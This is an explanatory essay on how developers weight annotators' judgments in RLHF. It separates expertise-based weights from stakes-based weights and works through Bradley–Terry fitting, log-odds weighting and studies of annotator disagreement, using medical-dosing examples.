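# Separating annotator expertise from preference strength when weighting human feedback

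## What human feedback is and two reasons to weight it

In AI training, human feedback means people's judgments of a system's outputs. Developers need it because, after its first stage of training, a language model only continues text the way its training text would have continued, including the rude, false and dangerous parts. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to train on instead, but people can read two answers and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. The standard method that uses these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who make them are called annotators.

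Annotators disagree, so a developer who trains one model on all their judgments has to settle, knowingly or not, how much each judgment counts. One person's judgment may deserve to count for more because that person is more likely to be right (an epistemic weight) or has more to gain or lose (a welfare weight).

### From a comparison to a changed model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version of the method in four steps. First, annotators rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators ranked the same outputs, the developer then combines their rankings, for example by majority. Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, to match the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods train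 the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they use the same judgments, so developers still have to decide how to weight them.

Annotators often mark their choice on a graded scale. One early interface at the AI company Anthropic had eight points, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards how strong each preference was. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred an answer to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some of the data comes from AI feedback, in which an AI model makes the judgments in place of a human annotator. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models.

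The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 50%.

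In training, the developer works backwards from the annotators' choices to find the scores that make those choices most probable. If seven out of ten annotators pick A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85.

The last step can then greatly widen that modest lead. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises straying from the starting model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives its ideal solution: multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score and τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescale. If two answers were equally likely at the start, then with τ at 1 the trained model favours A by 7 to 3, as the annotators did. With τ at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and the model almost never gives the answer that the three dissenters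 preferred. When the penalty is weak, the model's choice therefore depends almost entirely on which answer scores higher, and the weights can decide that.

### Equal counting is a choice of weights

The quantity that the developer maximises when fitting the reward model is an average over n comparisons. With the weights written in, it is

(1/n) × Σ w_i log P_i

where P_i is the probability that the formula gives to the choice the annotator actually made in comparison i. Standard practice sets every w_i to 1. That looks like the absence of weighting, but 1 is a number somebody picked. Give the three annotators who chose B a weight of 3 each, and B has 9 against A's 7. The best-fitting difference moves from 0.85 to −0.25, and the final training step now pushes the model the other way.

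Counting every label equally also gives more influence to annotators who label more. An annotator who makes 500 comparisons has fifty times the influence of one who makes ten.

An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives amount to rules for collective decisions, even if the developer doesn't think of them that way. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, given unlimited data and pairs drawn at random, the Bradley–Terry model's fitted scores rank outputs by their average probability of beating the other outputs. This voting rule is known as the Borda count.

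Their illustration is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while the poorer students lose advice they needed to work out how to pay for college. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 users gain 1 unit each and 20 users lose 20 units each. The result is a net loss of 320 units, but the labels split 80 to 20, just as they would if the 20 students had lost almost nothing.

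Equal weights can still be right when annotators are about equally good at answering a factual question, or when they have about equal stakes in a conflict of interests. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stakes in it. They accept one vote each as the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. A developer who doesn't know which annotators know more or have more at stake may do no better than to weight them equally. But equal weighting assumes that annotators are similar in these respects, which is often doubtful. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism, while real datasets come from people who differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

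Both kinds of weight are older than AI, and a person can accept one without accepting the other. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people several votes because he thought they judged public questions better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call that scheme unacceptable but argue for extra votes for people with more at stake. These arguments were about political decisions. The case for giving experts more weight is much stronger for questions like whether a dose of medicine is safe, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's vote.

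### The pharmacist and the patient

A woman with weak kidneys asks a chatbot how to take a new medicine. Answer A gives the correct dose for her kidney function, in the language of a prescribing manual. Answer B is easy to follow, one tablet with breakfast and one with supper, but it is twice the dose she should have. A pharmacist who compares the two answers picks A, while the patient picks B.

Both worries are realistic. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) scored chatbots on this task, and quality ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot, with worse results for patients who had weaker kidneys and took more medicines. An annotator who compares such answers will see wrong doses and needs training to notice them. Patients can also misunderstand a correct instruction. Northwestern University (2006) reported a study of medicine labels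 in which patients who read at or below a sixth-grade level could read back the instruction "two tablets twice daily", but only a third of the patients with limited literacy correctly explained what it meant.

If the developer counts the two labels equally, the fitted probability of preferring either answer is 50%. A and B therefore get the same score, and the reward model does not favor either the answer the patient cannot use or the one that could harm her. Counting the pharmacist's label three times puts A ahead by log 3, about 1.1, and counting the patient's label three times instead puts B ahead by the same margin. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the finished scores don't show which reason the developer had for the extra weight.

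The pharmacist deserves extra weight on the dose because she knows about doses, and that knowledge applies equally to patients she will never meet. The patient has a different claim to extra weight because the medicine goes into her body, but that does not make her better at judging the dose. A developer who tripled the weight of her label out of concern for her would train the model towards the answer that hurts her.

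The opposite mistake is to let the pharmacist's knowledge of drugs settle whether the instructions are clear. The patient is a better judge of that, because she knows whether she understood them. So she may deserve an epistemic weight on clarity and a welfare weight on, say, whether a side effect is worth putting up with, but neither on the dose. An answer with the right dose in B's plain words would probably please both women, but the developer can't learn that from a single choice between A and B. Lambert describes the general problem in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, where he says that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own circumstances into one number.

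Coyne draws a related distinction between annotators' judgments as evidence, which count because of what the annotators say, and as authority, which count because of who the annotators are. Epistemic weights correspond to evidence. Welfare weights are close to authority but differ from it, because in Coyne's account annotators get their authority from representing the public, and a person can have a great deal at stake without representing anybody.

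### Four quantities that come apart

Competence is the probability p that an annotator answers a given kind of question correctly. It can vary with the kind of question, so a pharmacist's p might be 0.95 for doses and 0.6 for whether a stranger will understand a leaflet. Confidence is how sure an annotator is of an answer. Preference strength is how much more an annotator wants one output than another. Stakes are how much a choice affects a person's interests, whether or not the person feels strongly about it.

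Epistemic weights should follow competence, and welfare weights should follow stakes. Unfortunately, confidence and preference strength are the two that annotators can report most easily, so developers have a standing temptation to use them as substitutes. Any two of the four can part company:

- Confidence high, competence low. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 98 lay people whether a doctor or an AI had written each of a series of medical answers. They were right 50 to 53% of the time, about what a coin would manage. Their average confidence was close to 3.9 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.
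- Preference strength high, competence low. A father badly wants the answer that recommends antibiotics for his son's cold. He cares greatly and he is wrong, since antibiotics do not work on cold viruses.
- Stakes high, competence low. *Misunderstanding of dosing regimen instructions among patients with chronic diseases receiving polypharmacy* (2023) covered 400 hospital patients who took several medicines each. Just over half, 50.8%, misunderstood at least one instruction about their own doses.
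- Confidence high, preference strength low. A copy editor is certain that only answer A spells the drug's name correctly, and hardly minds which answer people get.
- Stakes high, confidence low. A man on a blood thinner has missed last night's tablet. He reads two answers about what to do now and has no idea which to believe.
- Stakes high, preference strength low. A woman takes two medicines that interact dangerously and does not know it. She shrugs at the choice between an answer that mentions the interaction and one that leaves it out. In the same hospital survey, 93.5% of patients misunderstood drug interactions, so she would have plenty of company.

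Conversely, a user may loathe bullet points but lose nothing by reading them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that, in typical applications of their principle, feeling strongly about an issue does not entitle anyone to more power over it.

The coin-flip result alone would not disqualify lay people as judges of medical answers, because guessing who wrote an answer and judging whether it is correct are different skills. Shekar and colleagues tested the second skill more directly by having lay participants rate AI answers that physicians had marked as low in accuracy. The participants found them about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. A comparison from such an annotator may accurately record which answer she liked but contain very little information about which one was true. Reward models often give too much credit to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness,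 a familiar fault that *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) traces partly to gaps of this kind.

### The order of the work

Anyone who sets weights, or judges weights set by someone else, faces the following tasks. They are in this order because a weight can't be interpreted until it is clear what the label was about.

1. Decide what question each label answers: a matter of fact, a matter of what someone wants, or a mixture.
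2. Work out which formula each reason supports, from accuracy for epistemic weights and from stakes for welfare weights.
3. Estimate annotators' accuracy when there is no answer key, by truth inference, which recovers the likely answers and the annotators' competence together from the labels alone.
4. Check expertise directly, with test items whose answers the developer already knows, and by asking annotators in ways that bring out what they know.
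5. Measure preference strength and stakes, including the stakes of affected parties, people whose interests depend on how the system behaves and who may never label anything.
6. Keep reliability and preference strength apart inside the reward model, where a careless annotator and a nearly indifferent one can produce the same pattern of choices.
7. Choose when to defer to experts and when to defer to the people who will live with the result.

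## Deciding what question each label answers

When an annotator picks answer A over answer B, the developer records her choice but not how she understood the question. She may have meant that A is true, that most people would find A acceptable, or just that she liked it. Weighting her choice by her expertise could make sense in the first two cases, because she can be wrong about what is true or what most people accept. But she can hardly be wrong about what she likes, so giving that judgment extra weight needs a different reason, such as how much the outcome affects her.

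### Sorting questions by what would settle them

When two careful annotators disagree, the kind of disagreement depends on what could show that one of them is wrong. If a dosing table or a calculation could, they disagree about a shared fact. If it would take a survey, they disagree about a community's standards. For example, whether people in Glasgow find a word offensive depends on what people in Glasgow think, but a single annotator can still get it wrong. If nothing could, because the annotators simply want different things, their interests or tastes conflict. Coyne draws nearly the same distinctions.

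The amount of disagreement is a poor guide to whether a question has a right answer. Doctors can split evenly over a diagnosis that has one, and nearly everyone can share a taste. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) instead place tasks on a scale according to what annotators have to draw on. Counting how often a name appears in a document takes only attention, so they treat disagreement about the count as noise. Spotting sexist language draws on an annotator's own background and beliefs, so they want developers to keep that disagreement and study it. The scale is useful for planning, but it puts community standards and personal taste close together because both draw on background. Anyone setting weights has to separate the two, because some annotators know their community's standards better than others do.

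Many questions are mixtures, and "Which answer is better?" is the commonest. A developer can take one apart as follows.

1. Write down the question exactly as annotators saw it, with the instructions.
2. List every reason a sensible annotator might give for choosing A, and sort each reason by what would settle it.
3. Write a separate question for each kind of reason, and name whose view it asks for: the annotator's own, her community's or the developer's.
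4. Offer "I can't tell" and "I don't mind" as different answers, because one means low confidence and the other means low preference strength.
5. Try the questions on a few annotators and ask those who disagree why they did.

Pharmacists could answer "Is this dose correct for this patient's kidney function?" Patients could answer "How many tablets would you take, and when?", which tests their understanding better than asking whether the instructions were clear. Patients could also answer "If both answers were medically correct, which would you rather get?" Without the condition that both are correct, the patient's label would partly judge the dose, which is the pharmacist's question.

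Coyne recommends this kind of separation for whole training pipelines, with separate annotators and rules for each quality, and cites earlier work in which labels for separate aspects outperformed overall ones. He concedes that it takes more computing and leaves open how much each quality should count. With a single overall label, each annotator still has to decide how much each quality counts, and the developer never learns how she decided.

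Developers who inherit old labels can't reword the original question, but they can ask new annotators the separate questions about a sample of the same pairs and see which answers the old labels match most closely. Until they do, they have little basis for weighting the old labels by expertise or stakes.

### Small changes of wording

Asking annotators only factual questions and applying a rule to their answers can produce more violations than asking them whether the rule was broken. A developer might, for example, ask whether a comment contains an insult, then apply a rule against insults. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from people who judged the facts with labels from people who judged whether something broke a rule based on those same facts. The factual wording produced more violations. MIT IMES, the medical engineering institute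 that reported the work, gave the average gap as 8% for images used to judge dress-code violations and 20% for images of dogs. A system trained on the factual labels would therefore enforce the rule more harshly than people would. Balagopalan suggested that people may be more lenient when they know they are judging a breach, though the team did not test that explanation.

A single word in the instructions can lead annotators to answer different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, although they measured different things. If the developer responds by building a personalised model for each annotator, the confusion becomes permanent, and the developer does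 more work than clarifying the question would have taken.

Better wording won't remove all disagreement. OpenAI's 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, especially when the outputs were much alike.

### Extension, evidence and authority

A developer also has to decide whether and why an annotator's answer should count when the developer disagrees with it. Coyne describes three models of annotation that treat this disagreement differently. Under extension, annotators stand in for the developers, who lack the time to judge every case, so developers may overrule them freely. Under evidence, an annotator's answer counts because it is evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks. Under authority, it counts because annotators have some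 right to decide, much as a small legislature has.

A single annotator has no such right. Coyne thinks a group can gain it if the developer chooses the group at random or makes it representative, and agrees to be bound by the result. Developers seldom explicitly agree to be bound.

The choice affects the whole pipeline. The table lists what each model implies, according to Coyne. It splits the evidence model in two because facts and community standards need different treatment.

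| Model | Whom to choose | Typical wording | How to check labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Developers' own answers, or agreement between annotators | Majority answer |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this output true?" | Agreement between annotators | Usually the majority answer |
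| Evidence about community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither of those checks | Share of annotators giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither of those checks | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Agreement among annotators is a weaker check on facts than the table suggests. The lay people who found inaccurate medical answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers might still have agreed closely with one another. Accuracy can be estimated from agreement, but only with further assumptions about how annotators make mistakes.

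Representative samples are also not always the best source of facts. When the question is who an output might harm, Coyne favours a wide range of annotators over a proportional sample, because often only people in a particular situation can foresee how something will hurt them. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply one annotator in a representative sample of 100, which may be too few to identify those harms.

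OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT pipeline mixed these models. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the system "to our preferences", answered annotators' questions about borderline cases, and tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. These choices treat annotators as an extension of the developers' own judgement. But the researchers also asked candidates to assess their own ability to recognise sensitive speech for different groups, which matters only if annotators know things that the developers don't.

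Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the system, did not filter them by agreement, and hoped for a wisdom-of-the-crowd effect. Coyne classes this as evidence. He adds that the researchers also discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel, which weakened the independent judgment they were paying for, though he says they may have needed to.

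Authority and extension can't be combined, because a group can't decide independently if the developer removes everyone who decides differently. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators can't track both the developer's opinion and the truth when the two differ. They are compatible only if the developer's sole preference is that annotators get the facts right, and then the developer should choose people who know the facts. Evidence and authority are the most compatible pair. For example, a jury's verdict binds people partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how a court selects jurors.

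When a pipeline mixes models by accident, annotators may not know which job they have. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't specify by whose standards. Coyne suspects that such vague instructions are part of the reason annotators so often disagree. A company can also mislead the public by advertising that ordinary people shaped its system when its staff made the decisions, so that it appears to share responsibility it has kept.

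For four common tasks, Coyne recommends the following:

- For style, such as an excited or a neutral tone, use extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. No tone is objectively correct, and developers have a property interest in how their product talks.
- For offensiveness, use evidence about community standards.
- For political controversy, use authority, because the public should have a say in how systems handle questions that divide it.
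- For factual accuracy, such as a medicine's dose, use evidence about facts.

The advice on facts seems sound. The advice on style works for exclamation marks but less well for plain language, which looks like a matter of style but determines whether some patients can follow their instructions. A developer's property interest seems a weak reason to overrule those patients.

The political example shows why it helps to split questions first. Coyne asks whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a fact that a representative panel has no authority to change, but the panel has a much stronger claim to decide whether the chatbot should discuss it, which is a matter of policy. Who should prevail when experts and the public disagree is a separate problem, but the developer at least needs to know which of these questions the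 panel answered.

### When one vote answers two questions

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff showed in 1994 how badly a vote can go when voters answer different questions. Option A is in the interest of 40% of voters, and option B is in the interest of the other 60%. Separately, 80% of voters believe that B is for the common good and 20% believe that A is, and these beliefs are spread evenly across both groups. If the 40% vote for their own interest while the 60% vote for the common good, A gets all of the 40% plus a fifth of the 60% (12%). It wins with 52%, although it serves a minority and only a fifth of voters think it is for the common good.

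Exactly the same thing can happen in an annotation task. Suppose 100 annotators, who are typical of a chatbot's users, compare two answers about a medicine. Answer B warns about alcohol and answer A, which is shorter, doesn't. The instruction is "Choose the better answer." Forty annotators never drink, take the question to be about themselves, and pick A. The other 60 do drink and would be better off with B, but they take the question to be about users in general. Of these, 48 pick B, and 12 pick A because they wrongly think the warning doesn't help users.

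A wins by only 52 to 48, but training with a weak penalty (τ = 0.1) would turn even starting odds into odds of more than two to one for A.

If the developer had asked "Which answer is better for you?", B would have won by 60 to 40. B would also have won, by 80 to 20, if the question had been "Which answer is better for users in general?" A wins only when the developer adds together answers to different questions.

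Epistemic weights would not have repaired the data. If the developer scored annotators on whether they had chosen the answer that was better for users, all forty non-drinkers would fail, even though 32 of them know that B is better for users and were answering a different question.

Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, objects to Wolff that voters' mistakes do the damage and that the mixture of motives is harmless. If stakes are equal and everyone votes correctly for their own interest, the option that serves most people wins. If one voter then switches to voting for the common good, either she was already voting for the winner and nothing changes, or she moves her vote to it and its lead grows. The same is true of each further voter who switches. She also constructs a case in which everyone votes for their own interest but a fifth of the larger group misjudge it,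 and A again gets 52%.

She is right that Wolff's result depends on voters making mistakes. His key assumption, which the website Futility Closet quotes in *Mixed Motives*, is that "morally motivated individuals can make a mistake about what morality requires". But mixing the questions makes ordinary mistakes more dangerous. In her example, only the larger group makes errors. If a fifth of each group misjudged their own interest, A would lose with 44 votes, 32 from the smaller group and 12 from the larger. In Wolff's case, the errors are spread evenly and A still wins, because the smaller group isn't voting on the common good.

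Her reassurance also covers only people who vote in their own interest or in everyone's. A voter with the deciding vote who favors her family can tip the result against the common good. An annotator who answers with what they guess the developer wants to hear could do the same.

### Separating motives after the fact

Real voters seem to mix motives, often within a single vote. Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, studied 168 California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020. Their data are 96,213 survey responses from 31,007 people, collected shortly before each election, so they measure voting intentions rather than ballots cast. Their example is a measure that would raise property taxes to strengthen levees. Everyone may value protecting the community from floods, but each voter also has her own tax bill and flood risk.

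In their model, a voter's payoff from a policy at position k is

u(k) = −(k − θ)² + w × V(k)

θ is her ideal position on a single left–right line, so the first term gets worse as the policy moves further from it. V is the policy's common-good payoff, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for everyone, though voters have imperfect information about it. The weight w is how much she cares about V. A voter's ideal policy can reflect her ideology as well as her financial interests, so the first term doesn't measure only self-interest.

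A landslide may occur because nearly everyone thought the measure served the common good, or because the alternative was so extreme that nearly everyone's own position favoured the measure. To tell these apart, Kendall and Matsusaka assume that choices between policies are more often balanced around the political centre than around an extreme. When voters of different ideologies move together more than their positions predict, the model attributes this to the common good.

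They found that 74% of voters gave the common good significant weight. The abstract of an earlier draft, posted on Election Law Blog, gave a range of 46 to 87%. Removing the common good from the model shifted the average voter's probability of support as much as moving her 63% of the way from the median Democrat to the median Republican. It also changed the outcome of 13% of the propositions.

These numbers depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the voting data. Besides the assumption about centrist choices, the model assumes that party and county affect a voter's ideology but not her concern for the common good. The main version also assumes that voters receive information independently of one another. The results held when the researchers let members of the same party share information, and when they looked only at economic issues. Even so, what the estimate counts as altruism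 could be a moral conviction or an interest that all voters share. The two researchers also wrote for ProMarket that results might differ in other states or on other issues.

So a developer can learn little from the 74% about paid annotators comparing chatbot answers, but the method is more instructive. Separating two motives after the fact took decades of surveys and an untestable assumption, and it produced estimates for types of voter rather than individuals, because each person had answered only a handful of questions. A developer can instead ask each annotator two questions.

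### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often annotators disagreed in two preference datasets with several annotators per comparison, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

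They then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

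The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is probably right, although they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators. Mistakes still account for a large minority of disagreements, so a developer who treated every disagreement as a difference of taste would count some answers as preferences when the annotator had missed a false statement.

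Reward models largely fail to capture any of this. Zhang and colleagues trained standard Bradley–Terry models on the data and found that they scored one answer above the other by about as wide a margin when annotators had split as when they had agreed. Small score differences did not reliably identify the contested pairs either. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on every label instead of the majority's choice did not help.

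A reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer did better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer annotators preferred just as well. The improvement is useful but modest. The predicted spread also doesn't show whether a pair is contested because one answer is long or because one is false, and those cases call for opposite treatment.

AI feedback has the same weakness. An AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Whether to refuse is often a policy decision, and a developer who relies on such a judge leaves that decision to it.

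### Agreement is the wrong test for preferences

Developers often measure the quality of their labels by how much annotators agree. On the usual statistics, 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reported 0.25 on a preference task. Its annotators re-labelled comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data and matched the original choices 59% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

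Such low agreement scores would be alarming if the question was about a dose, but if it was about taste, they may describe the annotators accurately. In that case, a developer who removes dissenters to raise the score discards the preferences the question was meant to measure. This harms minorities most, since by definition they disagree with the majority more often than its members do.

Tighter instructions can raise agreement between annotators while making the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and focused on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

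For questions of preference, it makes more sense to check whether annotators agree with themselves. Someone who rates the same answer very differently a week later may have had no preference to record. In opinion surveys, people without an opinion often answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from datasets of this kind, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

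However, consistent labels don't show which question an annotator is answering. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test, and so will a colleague who always reads it as "kind". The developer has to ask them how they understood the question to discover the difference.

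## Calculating weights from accuracy and from stakes

How much a label should count depends on what the annotator was judging. If several annotators judge the same fact, such as whether a dose is correct, a developer can combine their independent answers by multiplying the likelihood ratios. If each annotator judges what would be better for herself, the developer adds up the gains and losses instead. Accuracy and stakes therefore need different formulas, and using the wrong one can give the wrong result even when the measurements are perfect.

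### Weighting judgments of a shared fact

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for counting everyone equally. Suppose a group votes on a question with one right answer, each member has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and members' errors are independent. A majority vote then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, calculates that with p at 0.73, a majority vote is right 82% of the time with three members and 91% with seven. If p is below one half, the vote becomes less accurate as the group grows.

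Condorcet's theorem assumes that all judges are equally good, so to weigh a pharmacist's answer against a patient's, a developer can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a dose is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone looks at it. A pharmacist with competence 0.95 calls it correct. She would do that 95% of the time if it were correct and 5% of the time if it weren't, so her answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Three lay annotators, each with competence 0.6, call the dose wrong. Each of their answers divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and together they divide them by about 3.4. The final odds are 5.6 to 1 that the dose is correct, a probability of 85%, even though three of the four annotators rejected it.

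Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the developer can simply count weighted votes. The weight of each annotator is

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the annotator is right, which is why people call this the log-odds rule.

| Competence p | Odds of being right | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 to 1 | −0.41 |
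| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

It would take eight lay annotators at 0.6 to outvote the pharmacist. The weights climb steeply near the bottom of the table because they depend on how rarely someone is wrong, so one annotator at 0.99 outweighs two at 0.9. An annotator at 0.5 is no more accurate than a coin toss and gets zero weight. Below 0.5 the weight turns negative, so the developer should count a "yes" as evidence for "no". That makes sense for a faulty sensor, but with a person it would be wiser to find out whether she has misread the instructions.

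The rule gives the most accurate decision possible if errors are independent, the odds start even, the developer knows each p, and each annotator is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that uneven starting odds change the total an answer needs to win but don't change any annotator's weight. If nine in ten of a chatbot's doses are correct, the count starts at ln 9, or 2.20, in favour of "correct", and an annotator with p = 0.9 who objects only brings the odds back to even.

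The harm from different mistakes can be handled in the same way. Suppose that approving a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The developer should then approve only when the odds are better than 20 to 1, which means a total above 3.00. Starting from even odds, the pharmacist's approval gives a total of 2.94, which is just too low. If one lay annotator agrees, the total rises to 3.35 and the dose is approved.

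When an annotator's accuracy differs between correct and wrong answers, her "yes" and "no" deserve different weights. Suppose she approves 95% of correct doses but also 60% of wrong ones. Her approval then has a weight of ln(0.95/0.60), or 0.46, while her objection has a weight of ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08. Lay annotators of medical answers may well be like this, given how readily Shekar and colleagues' participants trusted inaccurate answers. Using a single weight for such annotators would give their approvals too much influence and their objections too little.

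### How a weighted group beats its best member

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group of five members with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If one of the two best members decides alone, the group is right 90.0% of the time. A simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time, because the three weak members can outvote the two strong ones. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time.

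With the right weights, adding three members who are right only 60% of the time to two who are right 90% of the time can make the group more accurate than either strong member alone. The two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. The strong members agree on the right answer in 81% of cases. They split in 18%, and the majority of the other three is then right 64.8% of the time, which adds 11.7 points and brings the group's accuracy to 92.7%.

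Shapley and Grofman print the weights as 0.9542 and 0.1761 and label them natural logarithms, but they are base-10 logarithms. The natural logarithms are 2.1972 and 0.4055. The error doesn't affect their results, since a strong member has about 5.4 times the weight of a weak one in either base. But copying a weight from the paper into a list of natural logarithms would give that annotator less than half the correct weight.

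The exact weights often make no difference to the group's decisions. In this group, weights of 0.26 for each strong member and 0.16 for each weak one produce the same decisions, and so do 0.47 and 0.02. But only the log-odds weights, or fixed multiples of them, are right in every group, so a developer who uses them can calculate an annotator's weight once and keep it when colleagues join or leave.

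A member's influence can still change a lot when another member's competence changes. In a group with competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best member's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two, so she should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule, even though the other members' weights haven't changed.

The rule also covers community standards. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no independently correct answer exists, "correct" can mean whatever the majority of a very large population would choose. An annotator's p is then how often she predicts that majority's choice, whether or not she agrees with it. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), a machine-learning paper, derives the rule again for combining experts' predictions.

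When training a reward model, it is better to use these weights to pool the votes into a probability, and then train the model to match that probability, than to insert the weights into the usual training objective. Suppose the two strong annotators pick answer A as the accurate one and the three weak ones pick B. By Bayes' rule, the odds for A are 81 to 3.4, or 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the developer instead inserts the weights into the objective, the fitted probability is A's share of the total weight, 4.39 out of 5.61, or 78%. Both methods favour A, but the second gives it too low a probability. Pooling first also keeps negative weights out of the objective, where they can drive the fitted scores towards infinity.

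### When accuracy is uncertain

In practice, the developer has to estimate each annotator's competence. At best, she can usually get a record of how each one did on test items. Sometimes she has no such record and must estimate accuracy from the labels themselves.

Suppose that an annotator answers k out of m test items correctly. The obvious estimate of p is k/m, but an annotator who gets three out of three then has an estimated competence of 1 and an infinite weight. She would outvote everyone on the strength of three questions. Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive a better weight:

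w = ln((α + k)/(β + m − k))

Here α and β stand for what the developer expected before the test. They work like imaginary right and wrong answers added to the record. Setting both to 1 treats every competence as equally likely at the start, and gives these weights:

| Test record | Weight from k/m | Weight allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 1.39 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.61 |
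| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.19 |

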